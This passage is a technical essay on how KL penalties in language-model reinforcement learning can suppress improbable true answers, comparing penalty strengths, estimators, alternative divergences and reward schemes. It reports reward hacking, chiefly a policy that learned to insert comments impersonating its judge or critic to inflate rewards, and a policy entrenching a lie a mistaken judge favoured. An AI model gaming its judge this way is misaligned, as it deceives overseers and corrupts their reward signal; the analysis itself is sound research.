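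Adding a reward for sufficient and important reasoning fixed the problem without lowering accuracy. A KL penalty could help or hinder that remedy. In the gene example, the penalty is slightly lower with the written argument (7.24 nats) than without it (at least 8.18). If the reference model's correct answers were usually lucky guesses with no explanation, the penalty would be lower without the argument.

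## When the charge changes what a trained model says

In the gene example, the best policy names the right gene (T) more often than the textbook gene (F) only if the judge's reward for T exceeds its reward for F by more than 5.30β. When the penalty strength β is very small, almost any preference for the truth may be enough, but when β is large, even the largest possible preference may be too small.

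### Penalty strengths in published training runs

Developers who trained models on human preferences set β, the penalty's weight, to a few hundredths. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in the main runs of their 2020 work on summaries, and OpenAI used 0.02 for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. In 2024 DeepSeek used 0.04 for DeepSeekMath, which it trained with a new method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

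Penalties for reasoning models have since shrunk. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such training typically uses minimal penalties, such as a strength of 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1. Its own baseline, DAPO, is a variant of GRPO with no penalty. *ARMOR* and *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) both tested strengths up to 1 to find out what the penalty does.

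| β | Example | Extra reward that T needs over F | Rarest right answer that can win with a reward of 1 against 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strongest penalty in recent tests | 5.30 | 1 in 4 |
| 0.1 | Intermediate penalty in recent tests | 0.53 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.05 | Summaries, 2020 | 0.265 | 1 in 490 million |
| 0.04 | DeepSeekMath, 2024 | 0.212 | 1 in 72 billion |
| 0.02 | InstructGPT, 2022 | 0.106 | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |
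| 0.001 | DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 0.0053 | 1 in 2 × 10⁴³⁴ |
| 0 | DAPO, 2025 | any | any |

The last column assumes an automatic check that scores the right answer 1 and every other answer 0. It shows the lowest probability the reference can give the right answer if the best policy is to give that answer at least half the time. With such a check, the penalty hardly ever determines the answer at the strengths developers have used.

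The third column matters when the rewards for T and F are close. The margin of 0.1 from the earlier example was too small at β = 0.05 and 0.02, but it is about nineteen times the margin required for T at β = 0.001.

Because the effect of β depends so much on the reference, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) suggests choosing a target success rate and calculating β from it. For 90 percent correct answers, β should be 0.23 if the reference is right a tenth of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. The same formula gives 0.11 if the reference is right once in a thousand attempts. A developer who uses one β for a mixed set of questions therefore sets a different target for each.

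### The same β can charge different amounts

Penalty strengths from different training runs are hard to compare because the rewards have different units. When a reward model is trained on pairs of answers, the difference between two scores is usually the log-odds that people prefer one answer to the other. On that scale, a margin of 0.265 means that people prefer T to F in about 57 percent of comparisons, and a margin of 0.106 means about 53 percent. So even the older penalties required only a slight preference for the truth. Training would still have favoured F if people had found the textbook answer more convincing.

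GRPO changes the units again by subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of 16 answers contains one T with a reward of 1 and fifteen Fs with a reward of 0.9. The gap of 0.1 becomes 4.1, as would a gap of 0.001. A slight but consistent preference for T by the judge can then easily outweigh the penalty. But if the judge's scores also vary with a standard deviation of 0.18 for reasons unrelated to the gene, the gap of 0.1 becomes only about 0.55.

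The penalty's effect also depends on where the training code applies it. Shah and colleagues compared several ways of estimating the KL divergence from sampled answers. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gives, on average, the correct gradient, the direction in which training should adjust the model. The threshold of 5.30β applies to this version. Some code instead adds the log-ratio to the loss, the quantity that training directly minimizes. The penalty's gradient then averages zero, so on average it discourages neither T nor a lie. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way at β = 0.05 and 0.1 performed about as well as without a penalty.

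GRPO usually puts a different estimate in the loss. If ρ is the reference's probability for a token divided by the policy's, the estimate is ρ − 1 − ln ρ. Its average is the correct divergence, but Shah and colleagues show that its gradient is that of the swapped divergence, computed token by token. The swapped divergence charges little for an answer that the reference almost never gives. If every answer were a single token, idealized training would settle on

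$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{c-r(y)},$$

where *c* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With the earlier rewards (1 for T, 0.9 for F and 0 for everything else) and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, this policy outputs T 86 percent of the time at β = 0.05, compared with 3.6 percent under the penalty as written in the objective. If the reward for F rises to 0.99, T's share falls to about 5 percent. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction on improbable truths, and real answers have many tokens. But if it holds even roughly, models trained with GRPO's usual code are penalized much less for an improbable truth than the written objective implies.

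That doesn't make the GRPO version better in general. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics at β = 0.05, subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gave average scores 6 percent higher on mathematics and 19 percent higher on college science questions, in relative terms, than the GRPO version did.

### Weakening, removing and resetting the penalty

In the same experiments, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, using an automatic check for the reward and each model's starting version as the reference. Both models did worse as β rose from 0.05 to 1.

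The odds rule explains only part of this. At β = 1, even the best policy would answer correctly only 73 percent of the time on a question that the reference gets right half the time, and 23 percent of the time on one it gets right a tenth of the time. At β = 0.1, the rule predicts a loss of less than one percentage point on any question that the reference gets right at least once in 200 attempts, yet the models did worse at 0.1 than at 0.05. The penalty may have slowed learning in these fairly short runs, or it may have applied to particular ways of writing a solution as well as to the answer. The scores are averages over all questions, so we can't tell whether the losses were mainly on answers to which the reference gave low probability.

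A weak penalty can also help keep training stable. Large training runs are often asynchronous, meaning the model learns from answers that its older versions produced. Shah and colleagues found that highly asynchronous runs could become unstable without a penalty, while a well-placed penalty of β = 0.005 kept them stable. At that strength, T's reward has to be only 0.027 higher than F's.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, peaked and began to fall. They then returned to the best version and resumed training with a KL penalty toward it. Penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A penalty of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. They attribute the lack of improvement to the penalty being uniform, so that it suppresses useful departures from that version along with harmful ones.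 We would expect this if the penalty is the same for a true claim and an equally improbable lie.

In these runs the reference was the best version so far. Huang and colleagues also tried the original base model as the reference, which was weaker than the policy, and performance deteriorated rapidly. This is probably the closest published result to a test of a weaker reference, and it fits the earlier deduction that such a penalty can train a newer model away from knowledge it already has. But the result appears only in a footnote, without scores or penalty strengths. Performance also fell in the run without a penalty, so we can't tell how much of the deterioration the weaker reference caused.

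Developers can keep the policy from falling back on old knowledge by resetting the reference to a recent copy of the policy. If the policy names T 60 percent of the time when it becomes the new reference, the penalty for always naming T drops from 6.91 nats to 0.51. A reset also lowers the penalty for a lie that the policy has learned to tell 60 percent of the time, so developers lose some of the protection they chose an older model for.

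Huang and colleagues tested resetting the reference within their own training method, which replaces the KL penalty with correct answers sampled from the reference. Resetting it every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher accuracy than keeping it fixed. But their method trains on a question only if the reference produces at least one correct answer. If the reference gives the right answer once in a thousand attempts and the developer samples it 16 times, the method skips the question 98 percent of the time. A developer who replaces the penalty with this method could therefore still lose the questions on which a newer model has the most to add.

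Weakening the penalty can also make a model lose some of its correct answers. Dymetman shows this with a toy policy that writes sequences of three tokens, using a vocabulary of three. A checker accepts the nine sequences whose first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't represent the ideal distribution over those nine. At β = 0.2, it put 97 percent of its probability on three of them, though the other six would make up about half of the ideal policy's output. At β = 0.1, it put 97 percent on just one. This concentration is harmless when a question has one right answer, but if there are several, the rarer ones may vanish even when the penalty on them is very small.

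### Right answers that never come up

A right answer can also stay rare because the policy seldom samples it during training. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, T appears in only 1.6 percent of groups of 16 samples. The penalty doesn't cause this, because every log-ratio is zero at the start.

Training longer only slowly raises the chance that the policy samples an improbable right answer. The main runs by Shah and colleagues had 250 steps, with batches of 256 and five sampled answers per question. If each batch held 256 questions, the policy answered each question about 43 times during the run. If the right answer to a question had probability 0.001, and training on other questions did not raise it, the chance that it appeared at least once was about 4 percent. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards are equal, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce, and DAPO discards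 the group. So if a trained model rarely states improbable truths, the penalty may not be the reason.

A newer model that already names T 60 percent of the time doesn't have this problem. The log-ratio is 6.40 nats each time it names T, so the penalty applies from the first step, reducing the reward by 0.32 at β = 0.05 and by 0.006 at β = 0.001. An experiment on weaker references would have to start with a policy like this, because otherwise a failure to find the right answers could be mistaken for an effect of the penalty.

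### Games played close to human moves

Older evidence comes from games, where the score is known. In 2022 Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues added a KL penalty toward a model of human play to a program's search for moves. In chess and Go, the penalized search played better than the human model alone and predicted human moves more accurately. They then adapted the idea to a version of Diplomacy, a game of alliances, that had no negotiation. Their program predicted human moves about as well as the human model and played substantially better.

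Anton Bakhtin and colleagues used the same kind of penalty later that year to train Diplomacy programs through self-play. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two of these programs had higher average scores than every other player who played more than two games.

A moderate penalty toward a weaker model leaves plenty of room for improvement. Diplomacy probably makes the penalty look unusually good, though, because understanding how people behave helps a player cooperate with them. Average scores can also hide mistakes on individual moves. A program can beat most people and still reject a few excellent moves, like AlphaGo's move 37, because its model of human play gives them almost no probability.

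### When a judge supplies the reward

Many tasks have no automatic check. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Google DeepMind researchers, points out that even a coding assistant should write maintainable code, which tests alone cannot measure. The researchers expect developers to use current models to judge the next generation, so the judge will often be weaker than the model it judges.

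*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used competition-style mathematics problems and hid the known answers from the judge. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. On its own, the judge solved about 67 percent of the problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour.

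With a reward of this kind, the reward margin is the judge's acceptance rate for T minus its acceptance rate for F. At β = 0.05, the judge must accept T 26.5 percentage points more often than F. At β = 0.001, half a percentage point is enough in theory, but noise in the judge's votes then matters more than the penalty. If the judge accepts each answer about half the time, the average of eight votes has a standard deviation of 0.18. Training would need roughly 2,200 samples of each answer to bring the standard error of the difference down to half a point.

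In the debate version of the experiment, a critic argued against each solution before the judge voted. The same model played both roles and learned from both. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with debate, 72.6 percent with the judge alone and 77.3 percent with an automatic check of the answers. Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge and the check, although the version with the check had only one run. After the peak, accuracy held steady with debate but fell with the judge alone, even as the judge's rewards kept rising.

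In another experiment in the study, the researchers kept the solver fixed and trained only the critic, using the known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too noisy or too hard to sway. So a model that can recognize the truth may still struggle to convince a weaker judge, which keeps the truth's margin small whatever β is.

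The study does not test the effect of a KL penalty. The researchers used a proprietary training algorithm and do not mention a KL penalty in their description of the training.

The runs without a critic show why a developer might want a strong penalty. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by the time training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of its solutions contained one. Suppose such a comment raises the judge's acceptance rate by 30 percentage points, and the reference model would include one in only 1 of every 10,000 solutions. Always writing one adds at least 9.21 nats to the KL divergence, so β must be about 0.033 for the penalty to cancel the gain. A penalty that strong also suppresses T unless the judge favors it over F by a margin of 0.17. Lowering β to 0.001 would spare T, but the penalty for the comments would then be only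 0.009 in reward, which would hardly discourage the cheating.

A developer could try to improve the judge instead. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how much a critic helps a weaker judge decide whether a stronger model's answer is correct. It compared debate with a setup in which the judge heard only the model defending its own answer. The experiment used programming problems and logic puzzles and involved no training.

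The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. In those three, the judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. If a favourable verdict earned a reward of 1 and an unfavourable one 0, the average reward margin between right and wrong answers would grow by 0.073 to 0.10. By the odds rule, an increase of that size multiplies the odds of a right answer against a wrong one by about 4 to 7 at β = 0.05, and by about 1,500 or more at β = 0.01. In the gene example, the reference favours F over T by 200 to 1. If the judge initially had no preference between them, the increase would leave T well behind F at β = 0.05 but put it ahead at β = 0.01.

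Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Both conditions failed in the two pairs that showed no benefit. In one of them, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, showed some independent checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. A developer can test for both conditions before training. Because they tested only five pairs of models, the researchers treat the pattern as a well-supported hypothesis. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds added almost nothing.

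These figures are averages, and the margin for an improbable truth is probably smaller. A developer may choose a judge and a reference from the same older generation of models, or use one model for both. If both were trained on the old genetics textbooks, the judge is likely to rate T as doubtful for the same reason that the reference finds it improbable. The charge would then be highest on the claims with the smallest margins, which could even be negative. A critic might help by pointing the judge to the recent work, but a critic rewarded for defeating the solution would have a strong incentive to cite the textbooks instead.

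No published experiment appears to have measured the KL penalty on improbable truths when a judge supplies the reward. Huang et al. and Shah et al. varied β but used automatic checks to set the reward. The two debate studies used weaker judges but did not vary β, so neither shows how large a margin a judge would give a true claim to which an older model assigns almost no probability.

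## Penalties and rewards that treat improbable truths differently

Lowering β reduces the penalties for the right gene (T) and the lie (L) by the same factor. To treat the two answers differently, a developer has to change the form of the penalty, the tokens it covers, the reference model or the reward. It matters what information each change requires and whether it also reduces the penalty for L.

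### Other ways to measure the distance

Two common alternatives to KL are the total variation distance and the *chi-squared divergence*, which squares the policy's probabilities before dividing by the reference's:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1.$$

For a policy that always gives the same answer, the three measures charge as follows.

| Measure | Always the textbook gene (F), probability 0.2 | Always T or always L, probability 0.001 | Ratio |
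|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.8 | 0.999 | 1.25 |
| KL | 1.61 | 6.91 | 4.3 |
| Chi-squared | 4 | 999 | 250 |

The penalties are in different units, so their ratios are more informative than their raw sizes. The total variation penalty hardly depends on how improbable an answer was under the weaker model. Suppose the judge gives T a reward of 1, F 0.9 and everything else 0. With a total variation penalty of strength 0.05, the best policy always names T, while under KL at β = 0.05 it names T only 3.6 percent of the time. But if the judge instead gives L a reward of 1 and T 0.9, the best policy under the total variation penalty always names L. This illustrates Cohen and colleagues' warning that measures based on plain differences in probability protect poorly against rare bad outputs.

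A chi-squared penalty has the opposite effect. With the same rewards for T and F, T becomes as likely as F only when the penalty strength falls to about 0.0001, compared with 0.019 under KL. A developer might still choose chi-squared because it has a guarantee against *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high measured reward while doing worse on the true reward.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves the guarantee for a measured reward that correlates with the true reward on the reference's own outputs. Call the correlation κ, and measure each gain over the reference in standard deviations of the reward concerned. For a single answer, the argument gives

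$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big(\text{measured gain}-\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\Big).$$

The measured reward is the sum of a part proportional to the true reward and an error uncorrelated with it. The error averages zero on the reference's outputs. A policy can raise its average measured reward by favouring outputs with positive errors, but only by up to the error's standard deviation times the square root of the policy's χ² divergence from the reference. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) therefore sets the penalty strength to the measured reward's standard deviation times √(1−κ²), where κ is the correlation between the measured and true rewards, so a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty.

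A small KL divergence does not give that assurance, because the error can be very large on outputs that the reference rarely produces. Raising L from 0.1 to 10 percent incurs a KL penalty of 0.37 nats, the same as raising F from 20 to 59 percent. The chi-squared penalty is 9.8 for L and 0.95 for F.

The guarantee depends on κ, which the developer can measure only with true labels for a sample of the reference's outputs. In the gene example, a developer who trusts the textbook would label F as correct and find a correlation of 0.996 with the judge's rewards. The formula would then guarantee a gain of 1.8 standard deviations for always naming F and no gain for always naming T. With correct labels, the correlation is only 0.07, and the formula guarantees no gain for either. The guarantee therefore protects against lies but not against a shared factual mistake.

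*Correlated Proxies* found that chi-squared penalties often led to higher true reward than KL penalties and were less sensitive to the choice of strength. The penalties compared *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The benchmarks were designed to invite reward hacking, so good results on them show protection against bad rare behaviour but not how the penalties affect good rare behaviour.

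### A ceiling on the charge

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, put a ceiling on the charge by mixing the policy into its own reference. Their penalty, a *skew* KL divergence, is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\alpha\,\pi(y)+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

computed for each token. They set α to 0.8. If each gene's name were a single token, always naming T would then cost 0.223 nats and always naming F 0.174. The difference of 0.049 nats is worth only 0.002 reward units at β = 0.04, the strength they used, compared with 0.21 under ordinary KL.

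The penalty on a token can't exceed ln(1/α), which is 0.223 nats here, however improbable the token is under the reference. The log-ratio approaches this limit quickly. If a policy names T 1 percent of the time, ten times as often as the reference does, the log-ratio for T is already 0.198, so raising that probability further adds very little to it.

L gets the same reduction in penalty. At β = 0.04, the full penalty for a one-token lie is 0.009 reward units, which a judge's slight preference for the lie would outweigh.

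Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, then tested it on mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The mathematics score is the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts. The calibration error is the average gap between how consistently a model gives an answer and how often that answer is right.

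| Training with GRPO | Mathematics | TruthfulQA | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0% | 48.9% | 0.102 |
| No penalty | 61.0% | 35.0% | 0.210 |
| Ordinary KL | 51.0% | 48.0% | 0.125 |
| Skew KL | 60.0% | 46.5% | 0.132 |

Training without a penalty lowered the model's TruthfulQA score by 14 percentage points, compared with only 1 point under an ordinary KL penalty, which is a good reason to keep some penalty. The skew penalty kept most of ordinary KL's benefit on TruthfulQA and nearly all the gains in mathematics. Results were similar for a 7-billion-parameter model and for two other training algorithms. Every score was slightly worse with α at 0.9 than at 0.8.

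But the reference was the model's own starting version, so the TruthfulQA scores measure how well training preserved answers the model could already give. The automatic check also didn't reward lying. The experiment supports using a ceiling when the reward is reliable, but it doesn't show whether such a low ceiling would deter a policy from lying to a judge it can fool.

### Lighter penalties on some tokens

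In most texts a few tokens decide the outcome, and a developer could reduce the penalty only at those tokens. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied a small language model on a simple arithmetic task. They found "critical tokens" that strongly affected the final answer, and they made reinforcement learning more efficient by changing the penalty to favour exploration there. Nobody disputes the right answer in arithmetic, so the result is more about finding the answer than defending it against a plausible falsehood.

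Huang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *MGE-PO*, use uncertainty to set the weight of the penalty at each token. They measure the entropy *H* of the policy's distribution over the next token, divide it by the batch average *H̄*, and multiply the token's penalty by

$$w=1+0.2\left(1-\frac{H}{\bar H}\right),$$

with a floor of zero. A token of average uncertainty has weight 1, and a token of which the policy is certain has weight 1.2. The weight reaches zero at six times the average entropy.

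This raises the penalty for a policy that has settled on T from 6.91 to about 8.3 nats, because the policy's entropy at the gene's name is close to zero. The reduction applies only while the policy is still undecided. The skew penalty has the reverse pattern and barely increases as the policy grows more confident.

A developer could instead reduce the penalty when the reference's entropy is high. This would help T under an ignorant reference that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 genes, which has an entropy of 6.91 nats. A mistaken reference that gives F probability 0.9 and each of 100 other genes 0.001 has an entropy of only 0.79 nats. T would get little or no reduction there, even though its low probability results from a confident error. With either reference, L would get the same reduction as T, because both names would appear at the same position in the sentence.

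Adding the entropy weights to Qwen2.5-7B training raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks by a modest 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on which of the method's other components were active. Each figure comes from a single pair of training runs. Removing the penalty altogether lowered the scores by 4 to 7 points.

The same study suggests that confidence is an unreliable sign of truth. Of 3,840 answers sampled before training, 45.5 percent were confident (low entropy) but wrong, and only 4.5 percent were confident and right.

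### No training signal on the answer

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, train a model without known answers and treat its final answer separately from its reasoning. The model answers each question several times, and each attempt's reward is the share of attempts that agree with it. Under the usual version, majority voting, models eventually learned to give the same answer to every question, which guarantees agreement.

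Their remedy is to leave the answer's tokens out of the reward's training update, so the policy can raise its reward only by writing reasoning that leads to a popular answer. The main text keeps the KL penalty on the answer, but the proof in the appendix removes the penalty there too.

If a developer removes the KL penalty from the answer but still lets the reward act on it, the policy can assert either T or L there without penalty. The decisive step in the argument for T still incurs a penalty of 7.13 nats, so the policy has an incentive to leave the argument out. If the reward doesn't act on the answer either, the policy has to reach its conclusion through reasoning. A policy that can spot a flawed argument will then rarely conclude L from one, at least until training weakens that ability through the parameters that reasoning and answers share.

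Masking the answer worked well in the tests. Averaged over nine benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.3 percent with the full method, 41.4 with majority voting at its best checkpoint and 43.9 with known answers. When the researchers put the reward back on the answer but kept the rest of the method, the score fell to 42.2. Training was stable when the answer received a quarter of the usual signal, but collapsed quickly at three quarters. No run isolated the effect of removing the KL penalty from the answer.

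A reward for agreement is a poor way to promote T in any case. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, it almost never produces T, so F gets the votes. The reward would favour T only if the policy already did.

### Penalties and rewards that use correctness labels

Since no penalty computed from the two distributions alone can separate T from L, the most direct remedy is to add a label that says which answers are correct. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a penalty of this kind, called CoKL. It starts from the KL divergence with the reference first and splits it into three parts. Let *Z* be a model's total probability of answering correctly, and let π⁺ and π⁻ be the policy's distributions among correct and among incorrect answers. Then

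$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(Z_{\text{ref}}\|Z_\pi)+Z_{\text{ref}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^+)+(1-Z_{\text{ref}})\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^-).$$

The term that depends only on *Z* compares the policy's chance of being correct with the reference's, so it discourages the policy from being right more often than the reference. The last term encourages the policy to make the same mistakes as the reference. CoKL drops both and penalizes only KL(π⁺_ref‖π⁺), the difference between how the two models distribute probability among correct answers.

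If T is the only correct gene, raising its probability from 0.1 percent to 100 percent now adds no penalty, as long as the policy words T the way the reference does. Suppose the reference uses three sentences for T in the proportions 60, 30 and 10 percent. A policy that uses them 90, 5 and 5 percent of the time gets a penalty of 0.36 nats, however often it names T. CoKL doesn't penalize L either, so the reward alone has to discourage it. If the label is sound, L earns no reward.

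The study also derives the best policy's success rate when the penalty is the full divergence with the reference first:

$$Z^*=\frac{1-\beta+\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+4\beta Z_{\text{ref}}}}{2}.$$

When the reference model is right once in a thousand attempts and β = 0.5, the ideal policy is right 50 percent of the time with the KL penalty in the opposite direction from usual, and 0.7 percent of the time with it in the usual direction. At β = 0.1, the usual direction gives the higher rate, 96 percent compared with 90 percent. Under CoKL, the ideal policy is right 100 percent of the time at any β.

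In practice, the developer samples answers from the reference model in advance and computes the penalty on the correct ones. A question with no correct sample is left out of the penalty but can stay in the reward training, so improbable truths usually aren't penalized. *ARMOR* instead skips questions with no correct sample entirely.

The researchers tested CoKL on forgetting. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics, then on general chat, and measured how much mathematical skill remained. On a scale where 0 is the skill left without a penalty and 100 is the skill before chat training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 26 with ordinary KL, 73 with the reference-first version and 75 with CoKL. It learned chat about equally well with ordinary KL and CoKL. Most of the improvement over ordinary KL came with the switch to the reference-first direction, and the label added little. The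 reference already had the mathematical skills, so the experiment is better evidence about keeping old truths than about learning improbable ones.

GX-Chen and colleagues leave the penalty as it is and correct the reward. Their method, MARA, raises the reward for a good answer that is rare under the reference model until the answer becomes as likely as a good answer that is common under it. If T and F both count as good, T's bonus is 5.30β, which cancels the difference between their penalties. GX-Chen and colleagues report more varied output with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

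Both methods behave differently when the judge can make mistakes. The table shows the best policy when the judge gives every accepted answer the same reward and β is small enough that the policy almost never gives rejected answers. Each of the hundred lies in the third row has the same reference probability as L.

| Answers the judge accepts | Best policy under ordinary KL or CoKL | Best policy under MARA |
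|---|---|---|
| T only | T 100% | T 100% |
| T and F | T 0.5%, F 99.5% | T 50%, F 50% |
| T, F and 100 lies | T 0.3%, F 66%, lies 33% | T 1%, F 1%, lies 98% |
| F only | F 100% | F 100% |

When the judge accepts both genes, CoKL by design preserves the reference's ratio of 1 to 200. It would pull a newer model that favours T by 12 to 1 back toward the textbook answer, just as the ordinary penalty does. MARA offsets the penalty on T in that case, but it does the same for every rare falsehood that the judge accepts. Rare falsehoods usually far outnumber rare truths, so a developer should use MARA only with a strict judge.

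### A newer reference

Training the older model on the recent literature before freezing it as the reference would make it assign a high probability to the right gene. The penalty would then favour T over L without relying on the judge. Supplying the papers as outside evidence can have a similar effect. Neither option is available for an unpublished discovery, because the only source would be the policy itself.

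Resetting the reference to a recent copy of the policy does use the policy as the source. *ARMOR* found that resets improved accuracy, and the formula for the best policy suggests why. Suppose each round of training reaches its best policy, which then becomes the next reference. After *n* rounds,

$$\pi_n(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,n\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is the best policy for a single run with penalty strength β/*n*. Each reset therefore weakens the pull toward the original reference model, even if β stays the same. With β = 0.05 and a reward margin of 0.1 for T, the odds of T to F start at 1:200 and rise to 1:27 after the first round, 1:3.7 after the second, and 2:1 after the third.

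A lie can become more probable in the same way. Suppose the judge mistakenly gives L a reward of 1, T and F 0.9, and everything else 0. After three rounds, the policy outputs L about 67 percent of the time and T 0.2 percent. If this policy becomes the new reference, the KL penalty is 0.40 nats for always repeating the lie and 6.40 nats for always telling the truth.

Correcting the judge at that point doesn't undo the damage quickly. Suppose the judge now gives T 0.1 more than L. The best policy would name T 7.4 times as often as L with the original reference, but with the new one it would name L 55 times as often as T. It would take two further rounds with the corrected judge just to make T and L equally frequent. The developer might also have stopped checking by then, because a claim that the reference makes most of the time doesn't produce a large log-ratio that they would notice.

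The original model remains useful even after it stops being the reference. Before each reset, the developer can list the claims whose probability has risen most since the original and have people check them. The list would contain both T and L, so it doesn't settle which one is right, but it helps the checkers decide where to look. The skew penalty offers no such pause for checking because it mixes the current policy into the reference at every step, which amounts to a continuous partial reset.

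### Paying for surprises that prove true

A developer could also charge for surprise and repay the charge when the claim turns out to be true. Prediction markets have used a payment rule like this for two decades. The economist Robin Hanson devised the *logarithmic market scoring rule* so that a market could work with few traders. The market shows a probability *p*ₖ for each possible answer *k*. A trader can change these to new probabilities *q*ₖ, and when the truth comes out, the trader receives

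$$b\,\ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

for the answer *k* that proved correct. The number *b* sets the size of the payments. If the trader's probabilities are sound, the expected profit is

$$b\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}=b\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

If the market opens at the reference model's probabilities, an informed trader's expected profit is *b* times the KL divergence that the training penalty measures. When *b* equals β, the profit equals the penalty for the same disagreement with the reference.

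A policy's payoff in the market depends on whether it lies, but its KL penalty does not. Suppose the policy states a probability of 0.9 for T and divides the rest in the reference's proportions. If T proves correct, the policy earns 6.80*b*. If it instead states 0.9 for L and T proves correct, it loses 2.30*b*. The KL penalty is 5.89 nats in both cases.

Under Hanson's rule, a market maker pays a series of traders, in total, at most *b* times the surprisal of the true answer at the opening prices, or 6.91*b* for T. The developer therefore knows the largest possible payment in advance.

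Adding these rewards to an ordinary KL penalty doesn't cancel the penalty. Suppose training treats how often the policy gives each answer as its stated probability, and T is certain to prove correct. With *b* = β, the best policy names T only 18 percent of the time. The reward grows with the logarithm of that frequency, so most of it comes at low frequencies, while most of the penalty comes at high ones. With *b* = 10β, the best policy names T 97 percent of the time. A developer could avoid the conflict by having the policy write down its probabilities and excluding those statements from the penalty.

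The rule encourages honest probabilities only if the policy cares about expected reward, can't influence which answer is judged correct, and is scored against the facts. If a judge who trusts the textbook settles the question, the rule rewards predicting the judge's answer. Settling a question can also take years. For training, a developer could use questions that researchers have answered since the older model's training data ended, with that model's probabilities as the starting point. But the policy would have to learn to reason its way to the answers, because rewarding it for remembering them wouldn't prepare it for open questions.

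### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

When nobody will ever reveal the truth, a developer could compare what several respondents answer with what they expect others to answer. Dražen Prelec proposed a scoring method on this basis in 2004, the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how often the others will give each one. Let *x̄*ₖ be the share who give answer *k*, *ȳ*ₖ the geometric mean of the predictions for it, and *y*ⱼ the respondent's own prediction for answer *j*. A respondent who gives answer *k* scores

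$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+a\sum_j \bar x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}.$$

The first term rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second is a KL penalty for inaccurate predictions, weighted by *a*.

Suppose 10 percent of geneticists name T and 60 percent name F, but they predict, on average, 2 and 80 percent. The first term is then 1.61 for those who name T and −0.29 for those who name F, so T scores higher although most respondents reject it. This can happen because geneticists who have read the new work know that many colleagues haven't, whereas those who haven't read it expect nearly everyone to name F. Prelec and two colleagues later used the same comparison to pick answers. When they asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes, but "no" was more common than predicted.

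Honest answers are an equilibrium under Prelec's method, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. His proof assumes many respondents who share the same prior beliefs and draw the same conclusions from the same information. Other equilibria exist, so the method doesn't rule out coordinated dishonesty. It also rewards sincerity rather than truth, so if every geneticist believed the textbook, nobody would name T.

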